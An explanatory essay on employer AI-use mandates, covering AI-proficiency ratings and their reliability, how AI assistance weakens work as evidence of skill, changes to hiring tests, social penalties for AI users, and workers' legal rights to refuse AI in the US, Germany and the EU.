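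Geoff Charles, chief product officer of the financial-software company Ramp, describes a ladder for existing staff in *How to get your company AI pilled*. People at L0 use ChatGPT occasionally, and those at L1 have some experience with custom chatbots and Claude Code. People reach L2 by building an app that automates part of their job. L3 is for "systems builders," who make tools for everyone else. L2 and L3 both require building software, so a lawyer who is excellent at catching errors in AI-drafted contracts could stay at L1 for years. In *Employees who don't vibe code are 'probably underperforming'* (vibe coding is having AI write software from plain-language requests), Charles says that people still at L0 will most likely not stay at the company.

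Conductor, a software firm with 250 employees, rates everyone from "role model" to "does not demonstrate" on how effectively they use, innovate with and champion AI. Joe Taylor, its head of revenue development, says in *How Managers Weigh Employee AI Use in Performance Reviews* (Sweeney, 2026) that the company doesn't count how often people use a tool. However, championing AI reflects enthusiasm more than skill.

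### Whether anyone can rate it reliably

No published study appears to have tested whether managers' ratings of AI proficiency agree with each other or predict later performance. Employers are using these ratings in pay and promotion decisions without knowing whether they measure AI proficiency.

There is some evidence that working with AI is a distinct skill. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI model. A statistical model that gave each person separate abilities for working alone and with AI predicted their answers better than one that gave each person a single ability. The two abilities were correlated at up to 0.64, but at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI could not be predicted from ability when working alone. People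 who were better at inferring what the AI knew did better with it, but no better when working alone.

This finding supports assessing AI proficiency separately from general ability. But Riedl and Weidmann caution that it describes the whole group and does not establish any individual's rank, which employers want to know. The questions were also very different from office work, and the AI models are now old.

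People's ratings of their own AI skill are a very poor substitute for testing it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that compared self-rated AI literacy with scores on an objective test and found an average correlation of 0.055, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.16. All three studies came from one research programme, so the exact figure is uncertain. Verí also reports that scores on GLAT, a 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI, predicted performance on AI-assisted tasks better than self-ratings did. But Verí found no validated pass mark for workplace use, and no validated test of the full set of skills needed to supervise AI agents, such as limiting their permissions and recovering from their errors. Peh and colleagues found no published validation of the commercial coding tests that allow AI.

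Trained raters can agree about parts of the skill if the criteria are specific enough. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), three raters scored students' prompts on six defined components, and their agreement (kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.86. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), three raters scored how clearly people stated their goals to an AI on a scale from 0 to 3. Agreement between pairs of raters was lower, at 0.59 to 0.70, but the average of all three raters' scores was more reliable, at 0.85 on a related measure. A company review usually relies on one untrained manager interpreting a phrase such as "meaningfully higher level," so it is probably less reliable than the ratings in either study. Even perfect agreement about prompts would not show that good prompts lead to good work.

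Managers' opinions of the worker can also affect their ratings. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed code attributed to engineers of varying seniority. The supposed author's seniority biased the reviews, but disclosing AI use did not. If seniority also biases proficiency ratings, scores on a scale that expects more of senior staff may partly reflect that expectation rather than skill.

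### Counting results twice

A company that already assesses results has no obvious reason to assess AI use too. If AI proficiency improved the results, the company has already rewarded it in the review, and if it didn't, there seems to be nothing to reward.

Shuhua Sun, a management professor at Tulane University, told Sweeney about an e-commerce company that based about 20% of performance ratings on how effectively supervisors thought people used AI. Suppose two employees both score 80 out of 100 for results, but their supervisor gives one 90 for AI use and the other 30. Their totals are 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 90 = 82 and 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the supervisor's ratings of how they used AI.

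Defenders can reply that a year's results are a noisy measure of how good someone is, and that the damage from unchecked work may appear only after the review. AI can make results even less informative, as Peh and colleagues show for tests. If the AI alone passes a question with probability *c*, and a candidate can do the human part with probability *F*, the candidate passes with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*F*. When *c* is zero, candidates with an *F* of 0.2 and 0.8 pass 20% and 80% of the time. When *c* is 0.9, they pass 92% and 98% of the time. In jobs where AI can do most tasks acceptably, managers will have similar trouble telling people apart by their results. The differences between people will also matter less in those jobs, except where a failure is serious.

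When results are noisy, a second measure helps only if it adds information, and one manager's rating may be noisier than the results. An employer can check its own records to see whether, among people with equal results in one year, those with higher ratings for AI proficiency did better the next. If they didn't, the ratings are adding only error.

Another reply is that workers' results suffer at first when they learn to use AI, so reviewing them only on results discourages learning. In *Your AI Use Is a Performance Metric Now* (Rumage, 2026), Jamie Aitken of Betterworks, which sells performance-management software, says that people quickly return to old habits when the new skill isn't part of their goals and reviews, much as the law firm's paralegals did.

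This is a good reason to protect learning, but not to rank people permanently by method. Remote's paid hours protect learning, and so do the "AI growth goals" that about half of Mimecast's employees have set, such as learning to build a team of agents by the end of the year. Sun also described a media company that assessed an AI project by whether its direction was reasonable and the employee had tested the assumptions behind it, regardless of whether the project succeeded.

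The reply that some workers develop methods for their colleagues is harder to answer. Suppose an engineer spends 10 hours building a tool that saves each of 15 colleagues 2 hours a month. The team gains 30 hours a month, but a review of his own output would reflect only the 10 hours he lost. Crediting him for the tool doesn't count the same benefit twice, because his individual results leave it out. A Google sales employee quoted by Entrepreneur said in 2025 that reviews still depended mostly on sales figures, but that developing AI workflows for others to use was "rewarded."

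However, a colleague who writes an excellent checklist or spreadsheet deserves the same credit. Brannon, Coalition's president, says that employees often ask AI to do a whole task when pairing it with a spreadsheet would be more accurate. An employer could reward any method that colleagues adopt, without mentioning AI. In an article from SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, Richard Jackson of the accounting firm EY takes the related view that AI fluency should be treated as an ordinary part of the job. Meta's September guidance comes close to this.

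### Three engineers

Suppose a company employs an engineer who matches her colleagues' results without AI, another who uses AI all day and barely reads its output, and a third who maintains an old codebase on which AI works badly. Some of the criteria above would probably treat them as follows:

| Criterion | Equal results, no AI | Heavy use, poor checking | Old codebase, little use |
|---|---|---|---|
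| Remote's course | Passes if she takes it | Passes if he takes it | Passes if she takes it |
| Ramp's ladder | L0 | L2 if he has built an app | L0 or L1 |
| Zapier's 2026 engineering scale | Unacceptable | Capable, unless reviewers notice the poor checking | Unacceptable, unless she can show a clear benefit |
| Meta's guidance since September | Same rating as her colleagues | High until the errors surface | Depends on whether her manager allows for the old code |

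A results-based review could not fault the engineer who works without AI. She might do even better with it, but neither she nor her manager can know without a proper trial, so it is reasonable to ask her to run one on her own tasks. If she already has, and can explain where the tools failed, she has shown skill at judging which tasks suit AI, yet she would still be at the bottom of Ramp's ladder.

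The heavy user is the strongest argument for a separate criterion. If the company measures results by merged pull requests, his look excellent, even though reviewers lose time to his mistakes. A rating for checking would catch this if somebody examined his work closely. Counting later repairs and reviewers' time against his results would also catch it, and would apply equally to careless code written by hand. Sun sensibly treats accepting AI output without review as a performance problem, but places the fault with the system if the employee checked reasonably and the tool still failed.

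Engineers who work on old codebases are at the greatest risk of an unfair rating. At the company that asked for doubled output, AI helped much less in older repositories than in newer ones. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* warns that AI makes teams with fragmented tools or fragile infrastructure produce technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) faster. Richard Landers, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, told Sweeney that organisations must establish that their AI tools work before they evaluate people on using them.

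Her manager should therefore compare her with engineers who maintain similar code, if there are any. Otherwise the manager can look at her decisions. She might use AI to explain undocumented functions and draft tests, but not let it rewrite the parts that nobody fully understands. That would show good judgement about when to use AI, even though she would use few tokens and build no new app.

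## Judging what a worker can do when AI helped

To judge an engineer by her decisions, a manager has to know which ones she made. A good document or program used to be evidence of its author's skill, because people without that skill could seldom produce one. It is weaker evidence when a language model may have done most of the work, and the employer has to decide how much of the result to credit to the worker and how much to the tool. Requiring workers to use AI makes this harder because it leaves little unaided work for comparison.

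### How much a good result still reveals

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. Let *p* be the share of workers who are strong, meaning that they can do the job well without AI. Let *s* be how often strong workers produce good work and *w* how often weak ones do. The chance that the author of a good piece is strong is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

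Suppose half the workers are strong and AI helps the weak ones far more than the strong ones. The first two rows of the table are invented, and the rest follow from them.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong workers produce good work | 90% of the time | 95% |
| Weak workers produce good work | 30% of the time | 85% |
| Chance that the author of a good piece is strong | 75% | 53% |
| Chance that the author of a poor piece is strong | 12.5% | 25% |
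| Share of all pieces that are poor | 40% | 10% |

If an employer is 50% confident that a worker is competent, one good piece of work done without AI raises that confidence to 75%. One done with AI raises it to only 53%, and the worker would need about ten good pieces in a row to reach 75%. Poor work still counts against the worker, but it is much rarer with AI.

With AI, weak workers do good work 85% of the time instead of 30%. A firm that will always have the tool may gain far more from this improvement than it loses by not knowing which workers are weak. Not knowing becomes a problem when the job sometimes calls for unaided skill, or when the employer uses today's work to decide who can handle something harder.

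### What happened to written applications

The best evidence of a signal losing its value comes from Freelancer.com, an online market where freelancers bid for short jobs by sending a written proposal and a price. Before language models, tailoring a proposal to the job took effort, and more able workers found it easier. Economists call such a proposal a signal, after work by Michael Spence in 1973. A signal distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones only if it is harder for weak candidates to produce.

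In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how closely proposals for coding jobs matched the job description. Before AI writing tools spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being chosen as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After the tools spread, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, workers tended to have spent less effort on the more tailored ones.

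Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data to simulate a market in which proposals carry no information. In this simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fall by 5%. Employers are no worse off, because the lower wages make up for the weaker hires. They may therefore feel little urgency to find a better signal.

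Employers' actual response was less dramatic. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers the same platform for about five months after it introduced a one-click tool for writing proposals in April 2023. The correlation between how well a proposal was tailored to the job and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. It also fell for proposals written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which proposals had used it, so workers who still wrote their own lost much of the benefit. Employers relied more on the platform's reputation score, which is based on past reviews, and its correlation with being contacted rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, although five months may be too short to see one.

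Relying on reputation favours people who already have one. Good work used to be the main way for an unknown person to change an employer's mind. In the invented example, an employer thinks a junior has a 30% chance of being strong before seeing any of their work. One good unaided piece would raise that to 56%, but a good AI-assisted piece raises it only to 32%.

An employer knows more about its own staff than a client knows about fifty strangers, so the loss is probably smaller inside a firm. Individual effort also remained partly visible on Freelancer.com. When the same worker spent more time editing the AI's draft, their chance of an offer rose by about two-thirds of the average offer rate for each standard deviation of extra time.

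### When competition rewards cheap output

Promotions and bonuses depend on doing better than colleagues, which gives workers a reason to produce whatever raises their measured performance most cheaply. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model this with two kinds of effort. Creative effort means framing a problem and exercising judgement, and it yields more for people with more expertise. Mechanistic effort means routine work that follows rules, such as writing standard code, and it yields the same for everyone. In symbols, a worker's average performance is

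*μ* = *ν*(*a*, *θ*) + *ξ*(*b*; *γ*)

where *a* is creative effort, *b* mechanistic effort, *θ* expertise and *γ* the capability of AI. Better AI raises only the second term. The employer sees performance but not how the worker achieved it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows what happens as AI improves. A strong worker and a weak worker each need 30 points, and each chooses the faster method. The strong worker earns 6 points an hour by thinking for themselves and the weak worker earns 2, while both earn the same hourly rate by directing AI.

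| Points per hour from directing AI | Strong worker | Weak worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours of thinking | 15 hours of thinking |
| 4 | 5 hours of thinking | 7.5 hours of directing AI |
| 10 | 3 hours of directing AI | 3 hours of directing AI |

In the first row, performing well is three times as hard for the weak worker as for the strong one, so performance distinguishes them well. In the last row, it is equally hard for both, so performance gives no information about expertise. Qiu and colleagues prove the general result, including the middle case, in which the less expert workers cannot be told apart from one another but the most expert still stand out.

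Qiu and colleagues then compare people working for their own benefit with people competing for prizes. Competition makes everyone aim higher, but the least expert do so only by adding mechanistic effort, which they call performance manipulation. A firm that awards promotions by counting documents or merged code would therefore get a lot of extra AI output from the people with the least judgement to add.

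Their first remedy is to assess people on tasks that depend more on judgement than on routine production. Their second is to give larger rewards to the top performers, which in the model persuades more people to put in creative effort. The second is harder to accept for a workplace, because the least expert still respond to bigger prizes by producing more mechanistic work, and the model includes no colleagues who have to review it.

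The evidence for the model comes from about 1,500 programs that Qiu and colleagues analysed, from 28 data-science contests held on the website Kaggle between 2010 and 2021. Expert coders used a larger number of creative techniques than others did, but about the same number of mechanistic ones. All the contests took place before ChatGPT, so they support the model's claim that performance distinguishes people by skill when AI is weak, but they can't test what happens when AI is strong.

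The model also assumes that AI multiplies only routine effort, but Anthropic's experience with a hiring test casts doubt on that. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes a take-home test that more than 1,000 people had taken. Candidates had to make a program run faster on a simulated chip, which takes ingenuity. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026), Claude Opus 4 then outscored most applicants within the time limit. Hume made the test harder, but Opus 4.5 matched the best candidates. His third version uses odd, puzzle-like problems that Opus 4.5 could not solve, but Anthropic has since released stronger models. An employer that follows the first remedy may have to keep redesigning its tests.

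### How people judge colleagues who use AI

Colleagues who know that AI helped with a piece of work face the attribution problem too, and they often give the worker less credit. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, followed the experiment on workers' expectations, described earlier, with three on how others actually judge AI users. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, gives the details:

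- 1,215 people rated employees described as getting help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups. The employee's age, gender and occupation made no difference.
- 1,718 people acting as managers chose between a candidate who used AI daily and one who never did, and their pay depended on how well their choice performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer the non-user, while frequent users tended to prefer the daily user.
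- 1,006 people judged candidates for a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty disappeared for the digital task, where they thought AI users slightly better suited.

The participants were strangers reading short descriptions, and Reif thinks the effect may be weaker when the evaluator already knows the person.

Engineers rating code show a similar pattern. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, gave 1,026 engineers the same Python code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower than the others did, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. The research took place at a company with nearly 29,000 software engineers, according to HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*.

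Part of this discount may be reasonable. In the invented example, good work implies a 75% chance that an unaided author is strong and a 53% chance for an author who used AI, so a reviewer judging unaided ability should give the AI user less credit. That reasoning does not explain why women and older workers lose more credit for the same code. It is also hard to reconcile with Reif and colleagues' second experiment, where help from a colleague should have raised the same doubt as help from AI.

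The judgement can affect how people treat AI users as well as how they rate them. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that coworkers see AI users as dependent on the tool and help them less. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) presents evidence that people will give up some of their own resources to punish AI users.

### Whether a mandate removes the penalty

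Defenders of mandates hope they will end the penalty for using AI, because AI use no longer distinguishes one worker from another when everyone has to use it. No study has compared the same workplace before and after a mandate, but there is evidence from a company where AI use is nearly universal.

The Microsoft experiment from the last section found no such penalty. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, estimate that a note disclosing AI use lowered the author's rated competence by 0.03 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.13 lower to 0.06 higher. This interval rules out a penalty as large as the one Acar and colleagues found. Some reviewers may have overlooked the note, though comments mentioned AI four times as often when the note disclosed AI use. Almost 98% of the engineers themselves used AI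 to write code.

The penalty for using AI seems to depend on whether the reviewer uses it. At the company Acar and colleagues studied, only 41% of engineers had adopted the AI tool. Butler and colleagues report that the whole penalty there came from reviewers who had not adopted it, who rated AI users 0.46 standard deviations lower. Reviewers who had adopted it rated them only 0.02 lower. This suggests that a mandate would reduce the penalty most if managers had to use AI too.

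A mandate may achieve less than this. The adopters at that company presumably included many people who liked AI, and a manager who logs in each week to satisfy a rule may remain as suspicious as before. Butler and colleagues also cite thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI. People who favoured technology lost less trust, but they still lost some.

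An employer's rule that staff must use AI also does not bind its customers, who may think less of workers who use it. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people read advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger people. A clinic that required its doctors to use AI, and told patients so, might remove the stigma among staff and still lose patients.

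A mandate could also turn the penalty against people who don't use AI. In Reif and colleagues' third experiment, managers who frequently used AI preferred people who used it daily, before seeing any of their work. If most managers at a firm were like this, they might think less of an engineer who didn't use AI, even if her work was as good as her colleagues'.

Ending the penalty would not solve the attribution problem either. The Microsoft engineers had little other information, and they rated the author of identical code as 0.18 standard deviations more competent when the author's title was principal engineer rather than an entry-level one. Titles may count for more if everyone's work looks equally good.

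### What each kind of test measures

Finished work has become weaker evidence of a worker's ability, so employers have been changing how they test people, mostly in hiring. Each method tests a different ability.

| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with AI allowed | Assisted performance | A weak candidate whom the tool carried |
| Test without AI | Unassisted capability | Skill in working with AI |
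| Explaining or defending the work | Understanding of the result | Whether the person could have produced it |
| Finding planted errors | Ability to check | Whether the person checks without a warning |

Meta and Google have adopted interviews that let at least some candidates use AI. In an internal post quoted in TechRadar's *Meta says it will let candidates use AI in some job interviews*, Meta said the format was closer to the conditions in which its developers would work and made cheating with AI less effective. Meta also asked employees to volunteer for mock interviews, according to 404 Media's *Meta Is Going to Let Job Candidates Use AI During Coding Tests*.

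Google began piloting AI-assisted coding interviews in 2026. Exponent's *Google's AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026) reports that the pilot covers junior and mid-level roles on some US teams and that candidates use Google's Gemini model. Shibu's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* (2026) reports that interviewers assess "AI fluency," which includes prompting and debugging. Testing candidates' use of AI has spread beyond programming, and the Irish Times' *Job interviews are becoming AI tests* (2026) describes candidates for non-technical roles having to show how they would use AI tools.

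Neither Meta nor Google appears to have published results on whether people who do well in these interviews go on to do well in the job. The argument for them is that an interview that resembles the work should predict job performance better than one that doesn't. But if the AI can complete the task alone, almost everyone will pass, as in the Bayes example, so the task has to be one the AI often gets wrong.

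Most employers have not gone this far. *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration* (Demir, 2026) cites a survey by the interview software vendor CoderPad in which 34% of hiring leaders barred AI from interviews and assessments. LeadDev's *Think the technical interview is dead?* (2026) reports another survey in which none of 52 interviewers at the largest technology companies said they had moved away from algorithm puzzles. Smaller companies have changed faster.

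Employers who want to test candidates without AI now need to supervise them. TechSpot reports that in an October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers by the job site ZipRecruiter, 62.5% of those in the information sector required a formal skills test at the start of an application, and about 70% had moved such tests to supervised or in-person sessions. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, Google is probably preparing to hold more interviews in person because its chief executive wants to be sure that candidates have "the fundamentals." Google is therefore testing unaided ability while also trying out interviews that allow AI, which is consistent if the job requires working both with and without it.

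It is less clear whether coding puzzles that candidates solve without AI are worth keeping. Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at Anthropic, dropped the coding round for his team in October. He wrote on his blog that solving small problems neatly had been a weak but real predictor of success on his teams, but was no longer much use as one once Claude could do it. For now he looks in candidates' portfolios for small prototypes that show taste and principled thinking. AI can build those too, so unless he asks candidates about the choices they made, it is unclear how much of the work is theirs, which is the problem the test was supposed to solve.

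Asking people to explain their work is the easiest way to recover some of the lost information. In WashU's *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews* (2026), an engineering manager recalls letting candidates use any AI tools they liked and then asking one to explain part of the result. In the Bayes example, suppose strong workers can explain good AI-assisted work convincingly 90% of the time and weak workers 40%. A good piece followed by a convincing explanation then raises the chance that the author is strong from 50% to 72%, nearly the 75% that the piece alone used to give. Candidates can have AI coach them beforehand, which would raise the 40% figure for weak workers. Questions that change the problem, such as how the work would have to differ if the client had half the budget, are harder to rehearse.

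Such conversations also give confident speakers an advantage and leave more room for the interviewer's prejudices. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters and found that AI-written applications had reduced their trust in what candidates submit and pushed them towards "vibe checks," or gut judgements. The researchers worry that these judgements will worsen bias. An interviewer can reduce the risk by asking everyone the same questions and writing down beforehand what a good answer contains.

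Tests with planted errors measure checking, the part of the job that grows as AI does more of the rest. Ewing (2026), in *Is Anthropic's 'Cheating' Scandal the End of the Coding Interview?*, recommends "audit interviews," in which candidates verify AI output instead of writing code. But a candidate who expects errors will look harder than he would in ordinary work. Butler and colleagues' study illustrates how effort can depend on the setting. Three of their four pieces of code contained two to four planted bugs each, and some of the engineers left no comments, so the researchers began to require at least one partway through. These were experienced reviewers, but little depended on the result. An employer that wants to know whether its staff check routinely has to plant errors in ordinary work, and it should tell them that it does this occasionally, without saying when.

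### Matching the test to the job

Some jobs require unaided competence because a licence demands it or because someone could be hurt when the tool fails. A pilot has to be able to land when the automation disconnects, and a surgeon has to be able to finish an operation if the equipment fails. For these jobs, a supervised test without AI should decide whether someone may do the job, and good assisted work should not make up for failing it. Employers have to repeat the test because unused skills fade. An employer that requires AI in daily work should also give workers time to practise without it. Otherwise it will penalise them for a loss of skill that its own rule helped cause.

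Counting results from real cases is often too imprecise to judge a worker's skill. If an endoscopist's true rate of finding growths without AI is 28%, chance alone could easily put the measured rate anywhere between 10% and 46% over 25 examinations. Over 400 examinations it would still range from about 24% to 32%, which is barely enough to detect a fall to 22%. Testing endoscopists on recorded examinations with known answers is quicker, and everyone gets the same test. They also need to be tested with the software on and errors planted in its output, because they will normally work with it and have to notice when it misses something.

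Many other jobs never call for unaided work. Someone who writes marketing copy or builds internal dashboards can usually wait an hour if the AI is down, and a customer can see whether the result is any good. For these jobs, an employer should set a realistic task with AI allowed, then ask a few questions about the choices the person made. Barring AI would turn away some people who would do the job well, because how well people work alone only partly predicts how well they work with AI.

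Software engineers often fall between these cases. For an engineer who mostly approves AI-written changes, finding planted errors is a better test than solving a puzzle about sorting lists. An engineer who has to restore a payment system at night, perhaps when the AI tools are also down, should show that she can diagnose a fault without them. An employer should bar AI from a test only if it can name a situation in which the worker would have to manage without AI.

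## Who may refuse, and who answers for the result

An employer that can choose how to test its staff can usually also choose how they work. Employees agree to work under direction, while the employer pays for the tools, owns the output and answers to customers for it. US law treats control over how someone works as one sign that they are an employee and not an independent contractor. Most American jobs are "at will," so the employer can end them for any reason that no law forbids, and Coinbase needed no special power to fire engineers who missed its deadline. German employers have less freedom. Section 106 of the Trade Regulation Act lets them decide the content, place and time of work, but only at their reasonable discretion, within the limits of contracts and collective agreements, and with regard for a worker's disabilities.

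A worker who thinks the tool is bad, or that she works better by hand, therefore has no general right to refuse it, even if she is correct. To refuse, she needs a law that protects her objection, an agreement that limits the employer, or a duty to somebody else, such as a client or patient, that the employer cannot cancel. The Writers Guild of America negotiated such an agreement in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months. It let Hollywood screenwriters use AI if the company consented, but barred the company from requiring them to.

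### Religious and moral objections

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate workers' religious practices unless this would cause undue hardship. *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (Mollman, 2026) explains that the protection extends to sincerely held moral and ethical beliefs, even uncommon ones, and describes two workers who obtained exemptions from using AI. Erin Maus, a Unitarian Universalist software engineer in North Carolina, received an exemption in May 2026 after raising religious, environmental and ethical objections. David Durman, a humanist who edits grant applications at the University of Kentucky, received one in September. He objects to generative AI, though not to autocorrect, because people hand over their thinking and decisions to it.

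The university excused Durman only from personally using AI to do his work. He may still have to attend meetings that involve it, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that use it. The university can review the exemption as his job changes. When he applied, the university was encouraging staff to use AI but not requiring them to, and he asked in case it became compulsory.

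Both employers agreed to the requests, so neither case set a legal precedent, as Nugent points out in *The right to not use AI at work* (2026). A contested case would probably depend on whether the employer could show undue hardship. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Groff v. DeJoy*, this has required "substantial increased costs" for the particular business, rather than just more than a minimal cost. Suppose doing without AI costs $15,000 a year in lost output. A university with 33,000 employees would struggle to call that substantial, but a firm of five might not. The employer would also have to show that the loss is real, which is difficult when the gains from AI vary so widely between people and tasks.

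*When Faith Meets the Algorithm*, by the Canadian law firm Lerners, suggests that employers are in a weaker position if they describe AI use as "expected" but people can still do the job without it. On that reasoning, a memo like Shopify's would not by itself show that a worker has to use AI. An employer would have a stronger case if it had built the tool into a process that nobody can complete without it.

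Excusing a worker from using AI does not lower an output target that assumes its use, so she could win the right to refuse the tool and still be fired for producing too little. Neither Durman's case nor Maus's settled whether an employer must also lower the target.

Employers also need to know exactly what a worker is refusing. A Law360 article advises them to ask whether the objection covers only the worker's own use, and whether it applies to one product or to all AI, including AI running in the background. Ignoring such objections is risky. The National Law Review describes the case of an evangelical Christian who won nearly $600,000 after objecting on religious grounds to his employer's biometric hand scanner.

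Whether the law protects an objection to AI has little to do with how good the objection is. If two engineers refuse to use AI because of its energy use, only one whose refusal comes from a religious or comparable moral belief has a claim under Title VII. Political opinions and personal preferences do not count. Cha and colleagues' workshops included a consultant who had to "push" colleagues to use AI. Some of those colleagues might have had a claim in the US, depending on how deeply they held their ethical objections.

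### Disability and physical danger

The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations unless doing so would involve significant difficulty or expense. A blind analyst whose screen-reading software doesn't work with the required assistant could ask for a different tool or an exemption. The law could also entitle a programmer with an injured hand to a larger token budget than her colleagues get.

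Safety law gives workers a much narrower right to refuse. US rules can protect a worker who refuses a task because she reasonably fears death or serious injury, has asked the employer to remove the danger, and has no time to wait for an inspection. These rules cover only danger to the worker herself, so they would not help a nurse who fears that an AI tool will harm a patient.

### Monitoring, and what a German works council can stop

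An employer that enforces a usage quota has to record each worker's use. Steffens told a US House committee that American employers can in most cases monitor their staff without their consent or even their knowledge. AI logs can reveal more than most workplace records, because people type in what they do not understand. A worker who knows that a manager may read her questions has a reason not to ask basic ones, which defeats one of the purposes of a mandate.

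Under European data-protection law, employers may collect only the personal data their purpose requires, and they must tell workers what they collect. If the purpose is to find out whether a department has started using AI, a total for the department is enough, and reading individual prompts would be hard to justify.

German workers are also protected by works councils, which employees elect to represent them. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, in the translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, gives the council a say over technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees." According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021), the Federal Labour Court applies this to any device suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Most company AI accounts keep logs, so they would usually qualify. If the two sides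 cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides.

An employer that skips this step may be unable to enforce its mandate. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) warns that the council can seek an injunction to stop a system, and that a court may decide that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. This protects the whole workforce, including people who cannot object on grounds of religion or disability.

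The council's power over the order to use AI is less certain than its power over the monitoring. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from an employers' association, cites a Hamburg labour court that found no right of co-determination where staff used ChatGPT through private accounts. The employer could not see what they did there. The court also treated the employer's rules for using ChatGPT as instructions about how to do the work, which do not need the council's consent. Covington nevertheless advises employers to expect negotiation over clear rules on how to use AI. The different kinds of mandate would probably fare as follows:

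| Mandate | What the employer would need |
|---|---|
| Stated expectation, no tracking | To inform and consult the council, and perhaps its consent |
| Individual usage quota | Consent, because the logs can monitor performance |
| Bonus for measured time savings | Consent, because the council has a say over bonus rates |
| Rating scale for AI proficiency | Consent, because the council has a say over general assessment principles |
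| Compulsory course | To involve the council in how the training is run |

The council can also call in an expert to assess an AI system, at the employer's expense. Once an employer knows that a worker's job will change and her skills will no longer be enough, it must also discuss with her how she can adapt them.

German employers think co-determination takes too long and sometimes goes too far, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mitbestimmung im Betrieb* (2026). The complaint about speed is fair, since a tool can change several times during one negotiation, but a single agreement covering all AI tools would avoid much of the delay. The government has promised to make it easier to introduce AI and has asked unions and employers for proposals. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that in December the two sides agreed on a joint position about AI's economic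 opportunities but not on the role of co-determination.

### A weaker duty to train

The EU's AI Act gives workers no right to refuse AI, but it does require employers to help them understand it. From February 2025, according to the European Commission, Article 4 required employers to ensure that staff who use AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy." The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, weakened this duty. Under the new text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, employers have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any individual a specific level.

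A worker can therefore no longer argue that the Act entitles her to reach a sufficient standard before she has to use the tool. She can still object if her employer provides no support at all. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, warns that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. The Act also lets countries protect workers better through national laws or collective agreements.

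### Less control, the same responsibility

Workers who have to use AI usually remain answerable for its mistakes. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Technostress in the Age of AI*, analysed written answers from 121 software professionals in 26 countries. Twenty-two described having less ownership of or control over work they were still responsible for. One complained that developers still answer for the consequences of AI-written code but "have way less control over it." Another admitted to not deeply understanding code that someone or something else had written. Others said managers now expected features much sooner.

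The questions were about experiences that had caused difficulty or frustration, so the figure of 22 is a poor guide to how common the problem is. Thirteen people reported no difficulty with AI or said that it had made their work easier. The analysis also does not separate people who had to use AI from those who chose to.

Responsibility for the result can fall on someone who never used the tool. A product designer told Cha and colleagues that he had submitted code to his company's product without knowing how to program, and that he needed only an engineer's review. The engineer then answers for code that neither of them wrote. Designers in the study also said that decisions about adopting tools often put business value ahead of their daily needs, and many had no authority over those decisions.

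Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026) argue in *At What Cost?* that employers rarely measure the effort of supervising AI, although the quality of the work depends on it. Their position paper has no new data, but it identifies the main reason it can be unfair to require workers to use AI and then hold them responsible for the result. People should answer for an error only if they had a reasonable chance to prevent it. Workers under a mandate can't choose their method, and an output target can leave them without time to check the work.

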